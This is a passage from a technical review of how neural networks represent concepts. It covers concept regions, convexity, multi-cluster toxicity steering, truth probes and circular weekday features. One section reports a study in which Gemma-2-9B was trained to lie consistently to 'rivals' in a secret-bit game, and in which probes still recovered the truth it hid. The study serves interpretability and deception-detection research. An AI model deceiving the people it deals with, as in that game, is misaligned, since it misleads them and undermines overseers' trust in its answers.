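The older method is a special case of this one. If κ is the plain dot product h · h′, the density becomes h · (μ₊ − μ₋), and its gradient is the difference in means everywhere. With a Gaussian kernel, the gradient is still a kind of concept vector, but it varies with h. For example, two lions in the same cluster can have very different gradients. At (1, −0.5) the gradient is about (−0.02, 0.54), which points up towards the tigers, while at (0.5, −1) it is about (−0.54, 0.02), which points left towards the zebras. At the centre of the lion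 cluster it is tiny and points towards the cows. So a region can detect stripes here, but it doesn't give researchers a single vector they could add to every activation.

Crabbé and van der Schaar prove that regions from a kernel like this one do not change if someone rotates, reflects or shifts the latent space. Linear separability has a stronger invariance, because any invertible linear map preserves it. Stretching one coordinate tenfold changes which activations are neighbours, so it can change the region, but it can't make linearly separable sets inseparable.

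### Digits, heartbeats and birds

They compared the two methods on three networks. One recognises handwritten digits, another classifies recordings of single heartbeats as normal or abnormal, and the third is Inception-v3, a large image network they fine-tuned to identify 200 species of bird. For each concept they trained a kernel classifier and a linear one on 200 positive and 200 negative examples, and tested both on 100 examples from the test set.

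The kernel classifiers were substantially more accurate than the linear ones, especially in the last layers, and their accuracy tended to rise from layer to layer. In the layer before Inception's output, they averaged 93 per cent over the bird concepts, and tuning the kernel did not improve this. In two earlier blocks of the same network, some concept classifiers did no better than chance. The difference was much smaller in a second bird network, a ResNet-50, where the kernel classifiers averaged 89 per cent before the output and the linear ones 87 per cent, each plus or minus one point.

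Their explanation is that later layers have fewer dimensions, which leaves a hyperplane less room. This is convincing for the digits, because the last hidden layer of their digit network has only five numbers for ten classes. If each digit were a tight cluster in general position, Cover's counting theorem would give the number of ways to split the ten clusters into positives and negatives with a hyperplane:

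2 · (1 + 9 + 36 + 84 + 126 + 126) = 764,

out of 2¹⁰ = 1,024. About a quarter of all possible concepts made up of whole digits would be out of reach. With nine or more dimensions, none would be.

The same explanation works less well for the birds. The last hidden layer has 2,048 dimensions and there are 200 species, so if the species formed tight clusters in general position, a hyperplane could separate any grouping of them. Something else must limit the linear classifiers. Perhaps the species spread out and overlap, or the 200 positives include only a few photographs of each species. The fitting procedure may also matter. Crabbé and van der Schaar trained the linear classifiers by stochastic gradient descent at one fixed learning rate, but used a dedicated solver for the kernel classifiers. A linear support vector classifier would have been a closer comparison. The two-point gap on ResNet-50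 suggests that bird attributes may be nearly linear.

They also compared concept scores. Kim and colleagues' score for a class, as before, is the share of its images with a positive sensitivity to the concept. The new score is instead the share whose activations lie in the concept region. Crabbé and van der Schaar correlated both with the true share of images in the class that show the concept according to human annotations:

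| Data | Concepts | Correlation of region score with true share | Correlation of vector score with true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 4, such as loops and vertical lines | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 4 types of abnormal beat | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Birds | 112, such as wing colour | 0.86 | 0.52 |

The vector scores sometimes went plainly wrong. They linked American crows with yellow wings, for instance, and missed the curvature in the digit 2.

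This comparison favours regions by its design, however. The region score only records how often the detector fires. It makes no use of the layers after the measured one, and someone who looked up the human annotations and ignored the network altogether would get a correlation of 1.00. The vector score is about influence, and influence need not match frequency: every crow has black wings, but the network might recognise crows by their beaks. A fair rival to the region score would be the share of a class's images on the positive side of the linear probe's hyperplane. (The heartbeat correlations also rest on very little, since two classes and four concepts make eight pairs.)

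Crabbé and van der Schaar's last case is medical, and here the concepts turn out to be linear. They trained a network to predict death from prostate cancer, using records of 171,942 men. The inputs included two Gleason scores, which rate the tumour tissue, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors derive from them. Classifiers with a linear kernel, trained on the last hidden layer, still recognised each grade with 90 to 100 per cent accuracy. This is a little surprising for the middle grades. If the layer had arranged patients along a single axis of severity, grade 3 would have negatives on both sides, like lukewarm water. The layer probably spreads the grades over several directions.

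### Detecting a concept that the network does not use

A flexible enough classifier may find concepts that play no part in what the network does. In the example of the four animals, the two coordinates stood for family and habitat, and neither had anything to do with stripes. A network that never detects stripes could produce the same arrangement, and the region for "striped" would still contain all the striped animals and no others.

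A kernel classifier could also detect prime digits in new images very accurately, even though the network doesn't use the concept of primes. A good digit classifier puts the ten digits into ten distinct clusters, so the kernel classifier could learn to accept the clusters for 2, 3, 5 and 7 and reject the rest. The digit concepts in the experiment have the same weakness, because Crabbé and van der Schaar labelled them digit by digit. Every 8 counts as having a loop, so a classifier that recognises 8s by any means will also label the loop correctly.

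They address the worry about flexibility in two main ways. First, they measured accuracy on held-out examples, which matters because another kernel they tried fitted the training examples perfectly but did worse than the Gaussian kernel on new ones. Second, they refitted the classifiers with shuffled labels, 100 times per concept for digits and heartbeats and 25 times for birds. Nearly all the classifiers trained on the real labels beat the shuffled ones at the 5 per cent significance level.

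Both replies counter the objection that the classifier merely memorises its examples. They don't resolve the problem with primes, since the prime detector would also generalise to new images and beat shuffled labels. A better test would shuffle the concept labels among the ten *digits*, to compare "loop" with arbitrary sets of digits. If accuracy were equally high for the arbitrary sets, the result for loops would show only that the network can tell digits apart.

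Crabbé and van der Schaar have better evidence from a robustness check, in which they cut the birds out of the test photographs and put them in front of random scenes. The correlation between region scores and true shares fell only from 0.86 to 0.82, so the classifiers can't have relied mainly on habitat. They may still have relied on species. The heartbeat experiment avoids that problem, because the network learned only to tell normal from abnormal, and the four concepts are finer than its classes. But even there, the last hidden layer may preserve some of the raw signal. The same doubt applies to the prostate grades, since a simple rule determines the grade from two of the inputs (3 and 4 make grade 2, while 4 and 3 make grade 3). The activations of an untrained network would be a useful comparison.

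The choice of negative examples can also make a concept look easier to find than it is. In a small experiment with a network that classifies film reviews, Crabbé and van der Schaar tested for positive adjectives and got 87 per cent accuracy. The negative examples came from a collection of poems, so a classifier that only told verse from prose might have done just as well.

Later work has found that the same objection applies to linear probes. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested 148 concepts in a ResNet-50, training each probe on 50 positive and 50 negative photographs. With so few photographs and so many dimensions, a hyperplane separated the training examples perfectly for all 148. For each concept, they then trained a second probe to recognise the first probe's false positives, such as photographs without a horse that the first probe had classified as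 horses. Although the second probes were trained without any examples of the original concepts, they averaged 74 per cent accuracy on them, against 81 per cent for the first probes. The two vectors for a concept had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the vectors of "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that much of a probe's accuracy comes from things that merely accompany the concept, and they list *Concept Activation Regions* among the papers that rely too much on accuracy.

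Their general warning is sound, but the 74 per cent probably overstates the problem. The first probe did detect horses, and the false positives were selected using its scores. Suppose that its vector w were a perfect horse direction, and that photographs without horses varied around their average at random and equally in all directions. The false positives would be the photographs that happened to score high along w. A second probe trained to pick them out would roughly recover w, and would then detect horses without relying on any accompanying cue. Separating this effect from real shortcuts would require choosing the misleading photographs without using the first probe, for example by collecting photographs of empty stables and riders on foot.

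Concept vectors and kernel regions also vary with the random photographs used as negatives. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that the variance of a concept vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random photographs, and found broadly similar behaviour for kernel regions. However, Kim and colleagues' score can stay unstable even when the vector has settled, because it counts the signs of the images' sensitivities, and a small change in the vector can flip the sign of a sensitivity close to zero.

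### Convex class regions

Smoothness allows a concept to lie in any number of pieces. Convexity is much stricter, requiring the straight segment between any two points in a region to lie entirely within that region. Peter Gärdenfors's psychological theory of conceptual spaces holds that natural human concepts are convex, which would help people generalise from a few examples. Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) asked whether the classes of trained networks are also convex in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*.

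They used two measures. For *Euclidean convexity*, they took pairs of activations that the model assigns to the same class, placed ten evenly spaced points on the segment between them, and fed each point through the remaining layers. The score is the share of these points that the model still assigned to that class. For *graph convexity*, they joined every activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of activations along the path, excluding the two endpoints, that belong to the class. It is 1 if the two members are direct neighbours and 0 if no path exists.

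The graph and Euclidean scores detect different failures. If crossed and uncrossed 7s form two separate clusters, the graph score falls because paths between the clusters pass through other digits or don't exist. The Euclidean score falls only if the later layers classify points in the empty gap between the clusters as something other than a 7. The Euclidean score therefore matters more for steering towards an average activation.

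Tětková and colleagues tested networks from five domains. Each network had first learned from unlabelled data. They obtained its initial classes by training one linear layer on top while the rest stayed frozen, then compared the result with a version fine-tuned on the labels:

| Domain | Classes | Accuracy with frozen network | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs (ImageNet) | 1,000 | 47% | 84% |
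| Movement, from wrist sensors | 4 | 72% | 77% |
| Spoken digits | 10 | 64% | 99.9% |
| Newsgroup posts | 20 | 60% | 69% |
| Images of blood cells | 8 | 85% | 93.5% |

Convexity was well above chance in all five domains. With random labels, the graph score is roughly one divided by the number of classes, which is about 25 per cent for movement and 0.13 per cent for photographs. Fine-tuning generally raised both scores. For blood cells, graph convexity levelled off at 78.4 per cent before fine-tuning and 98.9 per cent after. Euclidean convexity always reaches 100 per cent at the last layer because what follows is linear, which is also why all of Walker's digit regions were convex. Only the Euclidean scores from earlier layers are therefore informative. In the movement network, for example, the score was already about 80 per cent at the first layer measured.

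The fine-tuned network also tended to be better at recognising classes that were more convex before fine-tuning. The correlation between a class's convexity in the frozen network and the share of its members recognised after fine-tuning was 0.22 ± 0.06 for graph convexity and 0.24 ± 0.06 for Euclidean convexity. Tětková and colleagues call this a strong association, but it explains only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation. It also pools five domains whose scores, they say, are not directly comparable, and 1,000 of the 1,042 classes come from ImageNet. Some classes may also just be easy to distinguish. If zebras look like nothing else in the data, their region will be convex before fine-tuning and the network will recognise them well afterwards, without the first causing the second. It would help to know whether convexity predicts anything that the frozen network's accuracy on the same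 class does not.

The study has since appeared in *Nature Communications*. In *Peeking inside AI brains*, an article from the researchers' university, Jensen (2025) quotes the study's leader, Lars Kai Hansen, as suggesting that convexity might be a useful indicator of what a model can learn. These correlations support little more than that. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, found that convexity in vision transformers also correlates with how well the models agree with human behavioural data. Neither result concerns concept vectors.

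### What convexity means for a single vector

If a concept's region is convex, adding the difference in means to the average activation without the concept gives a point inside the region, as it did for Walker's 7s. A hyperplane can always separate two convex regions that don't overlap, so each *pair* of convex classes has a concept vector.

A class can occupy a convex region and still not be separable from all the other classes by one hyperplane. At the last layer, the region of an ImageNet class is the intersection of up to 999 half-spaces, one for each other class and each with its own normal, so other classes can lie on every side of it. A single separating hyperplane is guaranteed only if the region without the concept is also convex. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) therefore tests concepts in photographs and reviews first in pairs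 and then each against the union of the rest.

A concept that combines convex classes may not be convex itself. Tětková and colleagues point out that the intersection of two convex sets is convex but their union need not be. In the four-animal example, "striped" is the union of tiger and zebra. Each animal has a convex quadrant, but the middle third of the segment from a tiger at (1, 0.5) to a zebra at (−0.5, −1) lies in the lion quadrant.

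## Toxicity and style: one concept in several clusters

Toxic comments include insults, threats, obscenities and attacks on ethnic groups, and a language model may well store these in different places, much as the four-animal network stores striped tigers and striped zebras. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* that a single steering vector is unreliable for such a concept. They propose moving each activation by a vector that depends on which cluster the activation is near. Their argument starts from optimal transport, the theory of how to turn one distribution into another with as little total movement as possible.

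### When one shift is optimal

Suppose the source activations (toxic ones, say) form a Gaussian cloud with mean μ₁ and covariance Σ₁, and the target activations form another with mean μ₂ and covariance Σ₂. We want a map T that turns the first cloud into the second and minimizes the average squared distance between a source activation h and T(h).

Whatever T is, its average displacement must be μ₂ − μ₁. The average squared length of a vector equals the squared length of its average plus its variance, so

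average of ‖T(h) − h‖² = ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + variance of the displacements.

Any map from the source to the target must therefore move the activations by an average squared distance of at least ‖μ₂ − μ₁‖². Only a map that adds the same vector to every activation reaches this minimum, and that map is steering with the difference in means. This shift leaves the covariance unchanged. If Σ₁ = Σ₂, it turns the source distribution into the target and is optimal. If the covariances differ, it matches the target's mean but not its covariance.

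In that case the map also has to reshape the cloud:

T(h) = μ₂ + A(h − μ₁), with AΣ₁Aᵀ = Σ₂.

Many matrices A satisfy this condition, because we could also spin a round cloud about its centre without changing its shape. Spinning moves activations for no benefit, so we need the A with the lowest cost, which is

‖μ₂ − μ₁‖² + tr Σ₁ + tr Σ₂ − 2 tr(AΣ₁).

Only the last term depends on A. Let B = Σ₁^(1/2) A Σ₁^(1/2), which has the same trace as AΣ₁. The condition on A becomes BBᵀ = Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2), and among all matrices B that satisfy it, the symmetric positive square root has the largest trace. Solving for A gives

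A = Σ₁^(−1/2) (Σ₁^(1/2) Σ₂ Σ₁^(1/2))^(1/2) Σ₁^(−1/2).

For Gaussians, no curved map does better. If both covariances are diagonal, A rescales each coordinate by the target's spread divided by the source's. With source spreads of 3 and 1 and target spreads of 1 and 1, it squeezes the cloud horizontally to a third of its width. An activation 3 units to the right of the source mean ends up 1 unit to the right of the target mean. The shift therefore differs between activations, even though each class is still a single cloud.

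### A target in two clusters

Now suppose the source is a round cloud at (0, 0), with half of the target activations around (4, 3) and the other half around (4, −3). Each cluster has a spread of 0.5 in every direction. The vertical line through (2, 0) is four spreads from the centre of each cluster, so it separates source from target almost perfectly. Adding the difference in means, (4, 0), moves the centre of the source to (4, 0), which is 3 units, or six spreads, from the centre of either target cluster. The probe's score doesn't show this problem, because it is the same at (4, 0) as at the centres of the two target clusters.

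The affine map helps only partly. Treated as a single Gaussian, the target has a vertical standard deviation of √(9 + 0.25) ≈ 3.04, so A stretches the source vertically by a factor of about six. Many activations still land in the gap between the clusters, and only about a third end up within two cluster standard deviations of either cluster's mean height.

Abdullaev and colleagues instead model each class as a mixture of clusters. Their method, CHaRS, has three steps:

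1. Run k-means on the source and target activations separately. Call the source centres aᵢ, with shares pᵢ of the activations, and the target centres bⱼ, with shares qⱼ.
2. Match the clusters softly. A matrix P gives the share Pᵢⱼ of all activations to send from source cluster i to target cluster j. Its rows must add up to the pᵢ and its columns to the qⱼ, and it minimises Σ Pᵢⱼ ‖aᵢ − bⱼ‖² + λ Σ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ. A small λ sends each cluster mostly to nearby ones, while a large λ spreads it over all of them.
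3. Give each source cluster the displacement Dᵢ = Σⱼ (Pᵢⱼ/pᵢ) bⱼ − aᵢ, and move an activation h by α Σ wᵢ(h) Dᵢ. The weights wᵢ(h) are proportional to pᵢ κ(h, aᵢ), where κ is a Gaussian kernel, so nearby clusters count for more.

This works well in the example if we steer from right to left, so that the scattered class is the source, as in detoxification. The cluster at (4, 3) is shifted by (−4, −3) and the one at (4, −3) by (−4, 3), so both end up at the origin. The difference in means would move them to (0, 3) and (0, −3) instead.

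Moving from left to right is harder because a single source cluster gives only one displacement, which is again the difference in means. We therefore have to split the source too, although it is one round cloud and k-means could cut it in any direction. If the cut is horizontal, the halves have centres at about (0, 0.4) and (0, −0.4), and the matching sends the upper half up and the lower half down. If the cut is vertical, both halves are equally far from the two target clusters, so the matching divides each half equally between them and the centre of each half moves to (4, 0).

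The width of the kernel also matters. With the good cut and a narrow kernel, the activation (0, 0.4) moves to (4, 3). With a wider kernel that gives the upper centre only 1.29 times the weight of the lower one, the same activation moves to about (4, 0.7), more than four spreads from the nearest cluster. The activation at (0, 0) moves to (4, 0) with any kernel, because it is equally close to both halves. A continuous map cannot split a connected cloud into two clusters without sending some points into the gap between them.

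### Toxicity and image style

Abdullaev and colleagues tested the method on three language models, having each continue 1,000 prompts that tend to elicit toxic text. They steered every layer in order, fitting the clusters at each layer after steering the earlier layers. The baseline was Linear-AcT, from *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2024), which shifts and rescales each coordinate separately. The table gives the percentage of continuations that a trained classifier and a language-model judge rated as toxic.

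| Model | Classifier: unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS | Judge: unsteered | Linear-AcT | CHaRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 2.93 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 10.8 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| Llama3-8B | 4.80 | 1.93 | 1.23 | 14.6 | 7.7 | 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.43 | 1.80 | 1.03 | 10.3 | 6.1 | 5.0 |

According to the classifier, toxicity was 21 per cent lower with CHaRS than with Linear-AcT on Gemma, 36 per cent lower on Llama and 43 per cent lower on Qwen. The Gemma difference amounts to one or two continuations in a thousand. CHaRS also harmed general performance slightly more. On Gemma, the score on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 53.0 to 51.8 per cent with Linear-AcT and to 50.7 per cent with CHaRS, and all three models became worse at predicting Wikipedia text. Some of the advantage might therefore come from stronger steering rather than from steering each cluster differently.

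The second experiment used FLUX.1, an image generator. Abdullaev and colleagues used 512 captions as the source and the same captions with "cyberpunk" or "sketch" style tags appended as the target. CHaRS scored better than Linear-AcT on automatic measures, inducing the cyberpunk style at a lower strength and keeping the images closer to their captions. Abdullaev and colleagues then showed pairs of images to 44 people, who preferred CHaRS for style in 79 per cent of comparisons for sketch but only 54 per cent for cyberpunk. They preferred it for faithfulness to the caption in 63 per cent for sketch and 60 per cent for cyberpunk. The images did not always stay faithful, however. As the cyberpunk steering increased, the horses in one picture turned into cars, which Abdullaev and colleagues count as preserving the meaning because both are means of transport.

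Neither experiment includes the obvious control, which is to add the plain difference in means. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, supplied it for toxicity, and also proved that the displacements in CHaRS always average to the difference in means. Multiplying each Dᵢ by its cluster's share and adding them up gives

Σ pᵢDᵢ = Σⱼ (Σᵢ Pᵢⱼ) bⱼ − Σ pᵢaᵢ = Σ qⱼbⱼ − Σ pᵢaᵢ = μ₂ − μ₁,

because the columns of P add up to the qⱼ. This holds for every matching, good or bad. CHaRS can therefore differ from the difference in means only for activations whose weights wᵢ(h) depart from the cluster shares.

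With its settings for toxicity, the released code fits four clusters to the averages of whole texts and then steers individual tokens. The four centres lie close together and far from any one token, so for the typical token the largest kernel weight was only 1.11 to 1.29 times the smallest. The average shift was within 3 per cent of the difference in means. When Makarov steered a single layer at strength 2, the cluster method and the difference in means produced identical continuations for about half the prompts. When he steered every layer with the original code, their outputs were statistically equivalent in toxicity and fluency on both models he tested, Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B.

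This makes it doubtful that the toxicity results have anything to do with clusters. On Gemma, Makarov did not find the reported advantage over Linear-AcT. He did not test Llama or Qwen, where the reported gains were larger. But the proof applies to those models too, so the clusters could matter there only if the kernel distinguished them much more sharply.

Makarov then built a version in which using many vectors could make a difference, with 32 clusters of single tokens and a narrow kernel. At strength 3 it left 37 to 39 per cent less toxicity than the difference in means on Gemma and 51 to 61 per cent less on Granite. When the difference in means was made strong enough to match its toxicity, the many-vector version was more fluent. A control built from the same clusters, which moved all tokens by nearly the same vector, also left about 30 per cent less toxicity than the difference in means.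 The many-vector version left significantly less toxicity than this control on Granite, but not on Gemma. At least part of the improvement could therefore come from finding a better single vector rather than from using many.

### A distribution of vectors

Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Single Concept Vector*, replace the concept vector with a Gaussian distribution of vectors, the *Gaussian Concept Subspace*. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird" and "town", they had GPT-4o write 5,000 descriptions with the concept and 5,000 without. They drew 1,000 of each at random, trained a linear probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. The mean and variance of each coordinate across the 1,000 probe vectors define the distribution, from which they could draw new vectors. The probe vectors had pairwise cosine similarities of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

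To test steering, they asked Llama-2-7B-Chat for angry film reviews and tried to make the reviews joyful. They used the average of the vectors drawn within one standard deviation of the mean, so the intervention was again a single vector. At its best strength, this averaged vector scored 2.98 for joyfulness, compared with 3.02 for one probe trained on all the data and 1.80 for the difference in means. The text was somewhat more fluent than with the single probe (4.9 against 5.9, where lower is better).

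Averages of vectors drawn within two to five standard deviations reached between 2.46 and 2.72. If each vector averages about 1,000 draws, they should be nearly identical, so the differences between their results are probably noise. The difference in means did worse by more than that spread, but the gap between the distribution and the single probe is far too small to matter.

The Gaussian Concept Subspace shows how precisely the data determine a vector, but it doesn't test whether a concept is homogeneous. Its spread is among probes trained on different examples, not among activations, so even a perfectly homogeneous concept would have some spread. In the example with target clusters at (4, 3) and (4, −3), nearly every probe would point to the right, so the distribution of vectors would be tight despite the gap between the clusters.

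### Regions with a centre and a few directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, model the activations themselves. They use a *mixture of factor analysers*, which divides latent space into Gaussian regions and describes each activation in region k as

h = μₖ + Wₖz + ε.

Here μₖ is the region's centre, the columns of Wₖ are ten directions in which its activations mostly vary, z holds an activation's coordinates along them, and ε is noise. The region's covariance is WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ, where the noise covariance Ψ is diagonal and the same for all regions. Shafran and colleagues fitted mixtures of 1,000 to 32,000 regions to 100 million activations from Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, without concept labels.

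To steer, they move the activation towards a place instead of in a fixed direction:

h′ = (1 − α)h + αμₖ.

Each activation h gets its own shift, α(μₖ − h). In the two-cluster example, steering towards (4, 3) with α = 1 would move every source activation to exactly that point, erasing everything else the activation encoded.

They tried this on the prompt "I think that" and had GPT-4o-mini rate the continuations for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. On Gemma, steering towards centres had a median score roughly twice that of either the difference in means or sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rebuild activations from a large dictionary of directions. On Llama, the median was about a third higher, except at layer 8. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked better than any of these methods.

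The comparison is not entirely fair, because Shafran and colleagues judged each centre against a description of its own region but the difference in means against descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. If regions tend to capture broad themes such as films, those themes may be easier to express after "I think that" than the features are.

The localisation results are more informative about where a concept is. In these tests, a method must find the part of an activation that holds a particular variable, such as a city's continent, so that intervening on that part changes the model's answer accordingly. On Gemma, the mixture scored 85.7 per cent for continent, against 71.7 for sparse autoencoders and 84.2 for DAS, which optimises interventions directly. The mixture scored lower than DAS for language (64.0 against 69.7) and country (60.0 against 67.7). In a further test, on the variable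 that tracks the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question, the mixture scored 80.2, the autoencoders 64.9 and DAS 92.0.

Shafran and colleagues then repeated the Gemma tests using only the regions' centres. The scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The model apparently represents continents mainly by which region an activation is in, and answer positions partly by where it lies within a region. A method that only finds clusters would therefore miss much of how the model represents variables like answer position.

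### From clusters to inhomogeneity

A single vector may still serve a concept whose activations form several clusters. *IDEEA*, by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), argues from steering performance that a concept's activations occupy several distinct regions. Its method clusters the activations of individual attention heads (parts of a transformer layer), matches the clusters one to one, and then picks a direction to suit each input. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the method improved a combined score for truth and informativeness by an average of 9.9 per cent over the best single-direction baseline.

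The improvement may have other causes. Wang and colleagues could tune the number of clusters from two to six, an option the baselines lacked. They also state that their matched directions average to the difference in means, but this is true only under extra conditions, such as equal cluster sizes. When the sizes differ, a plain average gives small clusters the same weight as large ones. Makarov's nearly constant control also weighted clusters equally, and its different average direction was enough to reduce toxicity considerably.

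Finding clusters doesn't prove much either, because k-means returns as many as we ask for, even from one round cloud. Real clusters may also have little to do with the concept. Abdullaev and colleagues illustrate theirs with groups of harmful instructions, and all four examples in the group labelled as theft and fraud planning begin with "Outline a", so the clusters might reflect the opening words as much as the kind of harm. Shafran and colleagues found that some of their regions covered a broad theme while others centred on a single word, such as "National". As the number of regions grew, they became mostly word-based in Gemma, while most remained thematic in Llama.

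The image experiment has the same problem because every target prompt is a source caption plus the same style tags. Clusters in the target are therefore likely to reflect what is in the picture, such as horses or dogs, rather than several kinds of cyberpunk. The source captions would then have matching clusters. Suppose the source clusters lie at (0, 3) and (0, −3), and the target clusters at (4, 3) and (4, −3). The concept region is in two pieces, six units apart, but the single vector (4, 0) moves each source cluster exactly onto its counterpart.

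What matters for steering is whether the *displacement* differs between clusters. A researcher could test this by pairing toxic comments with polite rewrites on the same topic and in similar wording, and computing a difference in means for each cluster. If those vectors agree about as well as vectors from random halves of one cluster, the clusters give no reason to use more than one vector. (Directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between single pairs' differences and the steering vector, applies the same idea without clusters.)

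### Truth directions across contexts

Jayabahu (2026) shows in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that another apparent sign of inhomogeneity, a vector fitted in one context failing in another, can be misleading. He used a game in which the prompt gives a language model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report the bit truthfully to an ally and give the opposite answer to a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for playing this way until it lied to rivals every time. He then trained linear probes to read the true bit from the last layer.

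A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. AUROC is the probability that a random example with bit 1 ranks above a random example with bit 0, so 0.5 is guessing and 0.006 is almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both contexts scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's failure doesn't show that truth has a different direction in each context or that the model had stopped representing it.

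This happens because the true bit and the answer the model should give are always the same with allies, so the training labels fit both equally well. Suppose the activation stores the true bit as ±1 in its first coordinate and the required answer as ±2 in its second. With allies, the activations are (1, 2) and (−1, −2), and their difference is (2, 4). With rivals, they are (1, −2) for a true bit of 1 and (−1, 2) for 0. Their dot products with (2, 4) are −6 and 6, so both signs are wrong. If we pool both contexts, the difference in means is (2, 0), which gives the correct sign in all four cases. One vector is therefore enough, even though each value of the bit occupies two separate clusters.

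Some of the improvement may have come from training on twice as many examples, and the probe might only be reading a copy of the bit from the prompt. To check for copying, Jayabahu made the model work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe trained on both contexts then did no better than chance up to layer 16, but scored 1.000 in later layers. He ran this check on a model that he had instructed to deceive, which did so less reliably.

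Retraining a probe for each context can also exaggerate the differences between contexts. Across 14 variants of the prompt in Llama-3.1-8B, retrained probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while one fixed probe scored at least 0.875 on every variant.

A single direction may not always be enough. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) reports that truthfulness probes generally fail on new tasks, and that the directions for different tasks are nearly unrelated. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), the accuracy of truth probes fell to chance when judging a statement required counting over a list of more than two items. A direction that works for several tasks could still exist in such cases, and the way to look for it is to train a probe on all of them together.

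Even if a vector common to all contexts exists, it may be a poor choice for steering. Jayabahu steered a Gemma model that had been instructed to deceive. When the bit was 1, steering with the probe trained on both ally and rival contexts varied the share of truthful answers to rivals only between 37 and 52 per cent. The ally-only probe varied it between 16 and 93 per cent, although it was worse at detecting the truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* similarly reports that steering along domain-specific directions made models more confident in correct answers, while steering along the direction common to all domains made them slightly worse. In Jayabahu's game, the ally-only vector may steer more strongly because it could also encode the answer the model is about to give, an ambiguity that made it a worse probe.

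## Weekdays and other ordered concepts that lie on curves

Unlike the different kinds of toxic comment, the days of the week have a natural order, and this order shows up in the activations of language models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the activations for the seven days lie around a circle in calendar order, with Sunday next to Monday. The twelve months also form a circle. They found both circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B by grouping the directions of a sparse autoencoder by similarity.

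A circle takes up two dimensions, but so do two unrelated one-dimensional concepts. To tell these cases apart, Engels and colleagues call a feature *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent parts, or into parts that are never active together. They give latitude and longitude as an example of a feature that can be split. A point on the unit circle can't be split this way because its coordinates depend on each other. For example, if x is 1, y must be 0.

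They then tested whether the models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday questions right and 125 of 144 month questions, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. GPT-2 got only 8 and 10 although it has both circles, so having a circle is no guarantee of being able to calculate with it. For the two larger models, Engels and colleagues trained a linear map from the activation to the point

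(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)),

where k is the number of the day. They used this map to write a different day into the activation and replaced everything else in it with the average over all prompts. In early layers this changed the answers almost as much as swapping in the whole activation from a prompt about the other day. They also tried points inside and outside the circle, and Mistral's answer depended mainly on the angle.

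### Seven days on a circle

If the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at angle 0, with each day 360/7 ≈ 51.4 degrees after the one before, a probe for Monday can use the direction (1, 0). Monday then scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday score cos 51.4° ≈ 0.62, and the other days score less, so a threshold of 0.81 separates Monday from the rest. Every other day can be separated in the same way, whereas on a straight line only the two end values could be, as in the lukewarm water example.

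The circle has no single direction for "later in the week". The vector from Monday to Tuesday points at 116 degrees, and each following step turns by another 51.4 degrees. The seven steps add up to zero, so the difference in means between the days' successors and the days themselves is zero, as it was for stripes in the four-animal example. Using one step for all days doesn't work either, because adding the Monday-to-Tuesday vector to Friday turns it back by 41 degrees, most of the way to Thursday.

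A single direction can put at most five consecutive days in order. For Monday to Friday, the best choice points at 193 degrees and gives these scores:

| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.97 | −0.78 | 0 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 |

The working week is in order, but Saturday falls between Wednesday and Thursday, and Sunday between Tuesday and Wednesday.

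Now suppose that we steer from Monday to Thursday in a straight line. The two days are 154.3 degrees apart, so the midpoint of the line is at a distance of

cos(154.3°/2) ≈ 0.22

from the centre. None of the seven activations is anywhere near this point. The closest, Tuesday and Wednesday, are 0.81 away, and the furthest, Saturday, is 1.22 away.

If later layers read only the angle, the straight path would still pass through the days in the right order. But 36 per cent of its length would lie in Monday's sector, 14 per cent each in Tuesday's and Wednesday's, and 36 per cent in Thursday's. It would also pass through Tuesday and Wednesday at less than a third of the normal radius, where a readout that depends on radius would give only a weak signal.

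### Steering along a fitted curve

The obvious alternative is to follow the circle. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, do this for any concept whose values have a known order. They worked mostly with Llama 3.1 8B, at layer 28 of 32, and with questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" Fitting the curve takes four steps:

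1. Record the activation at the position where the model is about to answer.
2. Keep the 64 directions in which these activations vary most.
3. Average the activations of all questions with the same answer, which gives one centre per day.
4. Draw a smooth curve through the centres in order (a cubic spline, made of cubic pieces that join without kinks), and close it into a loop for weekdays and months.

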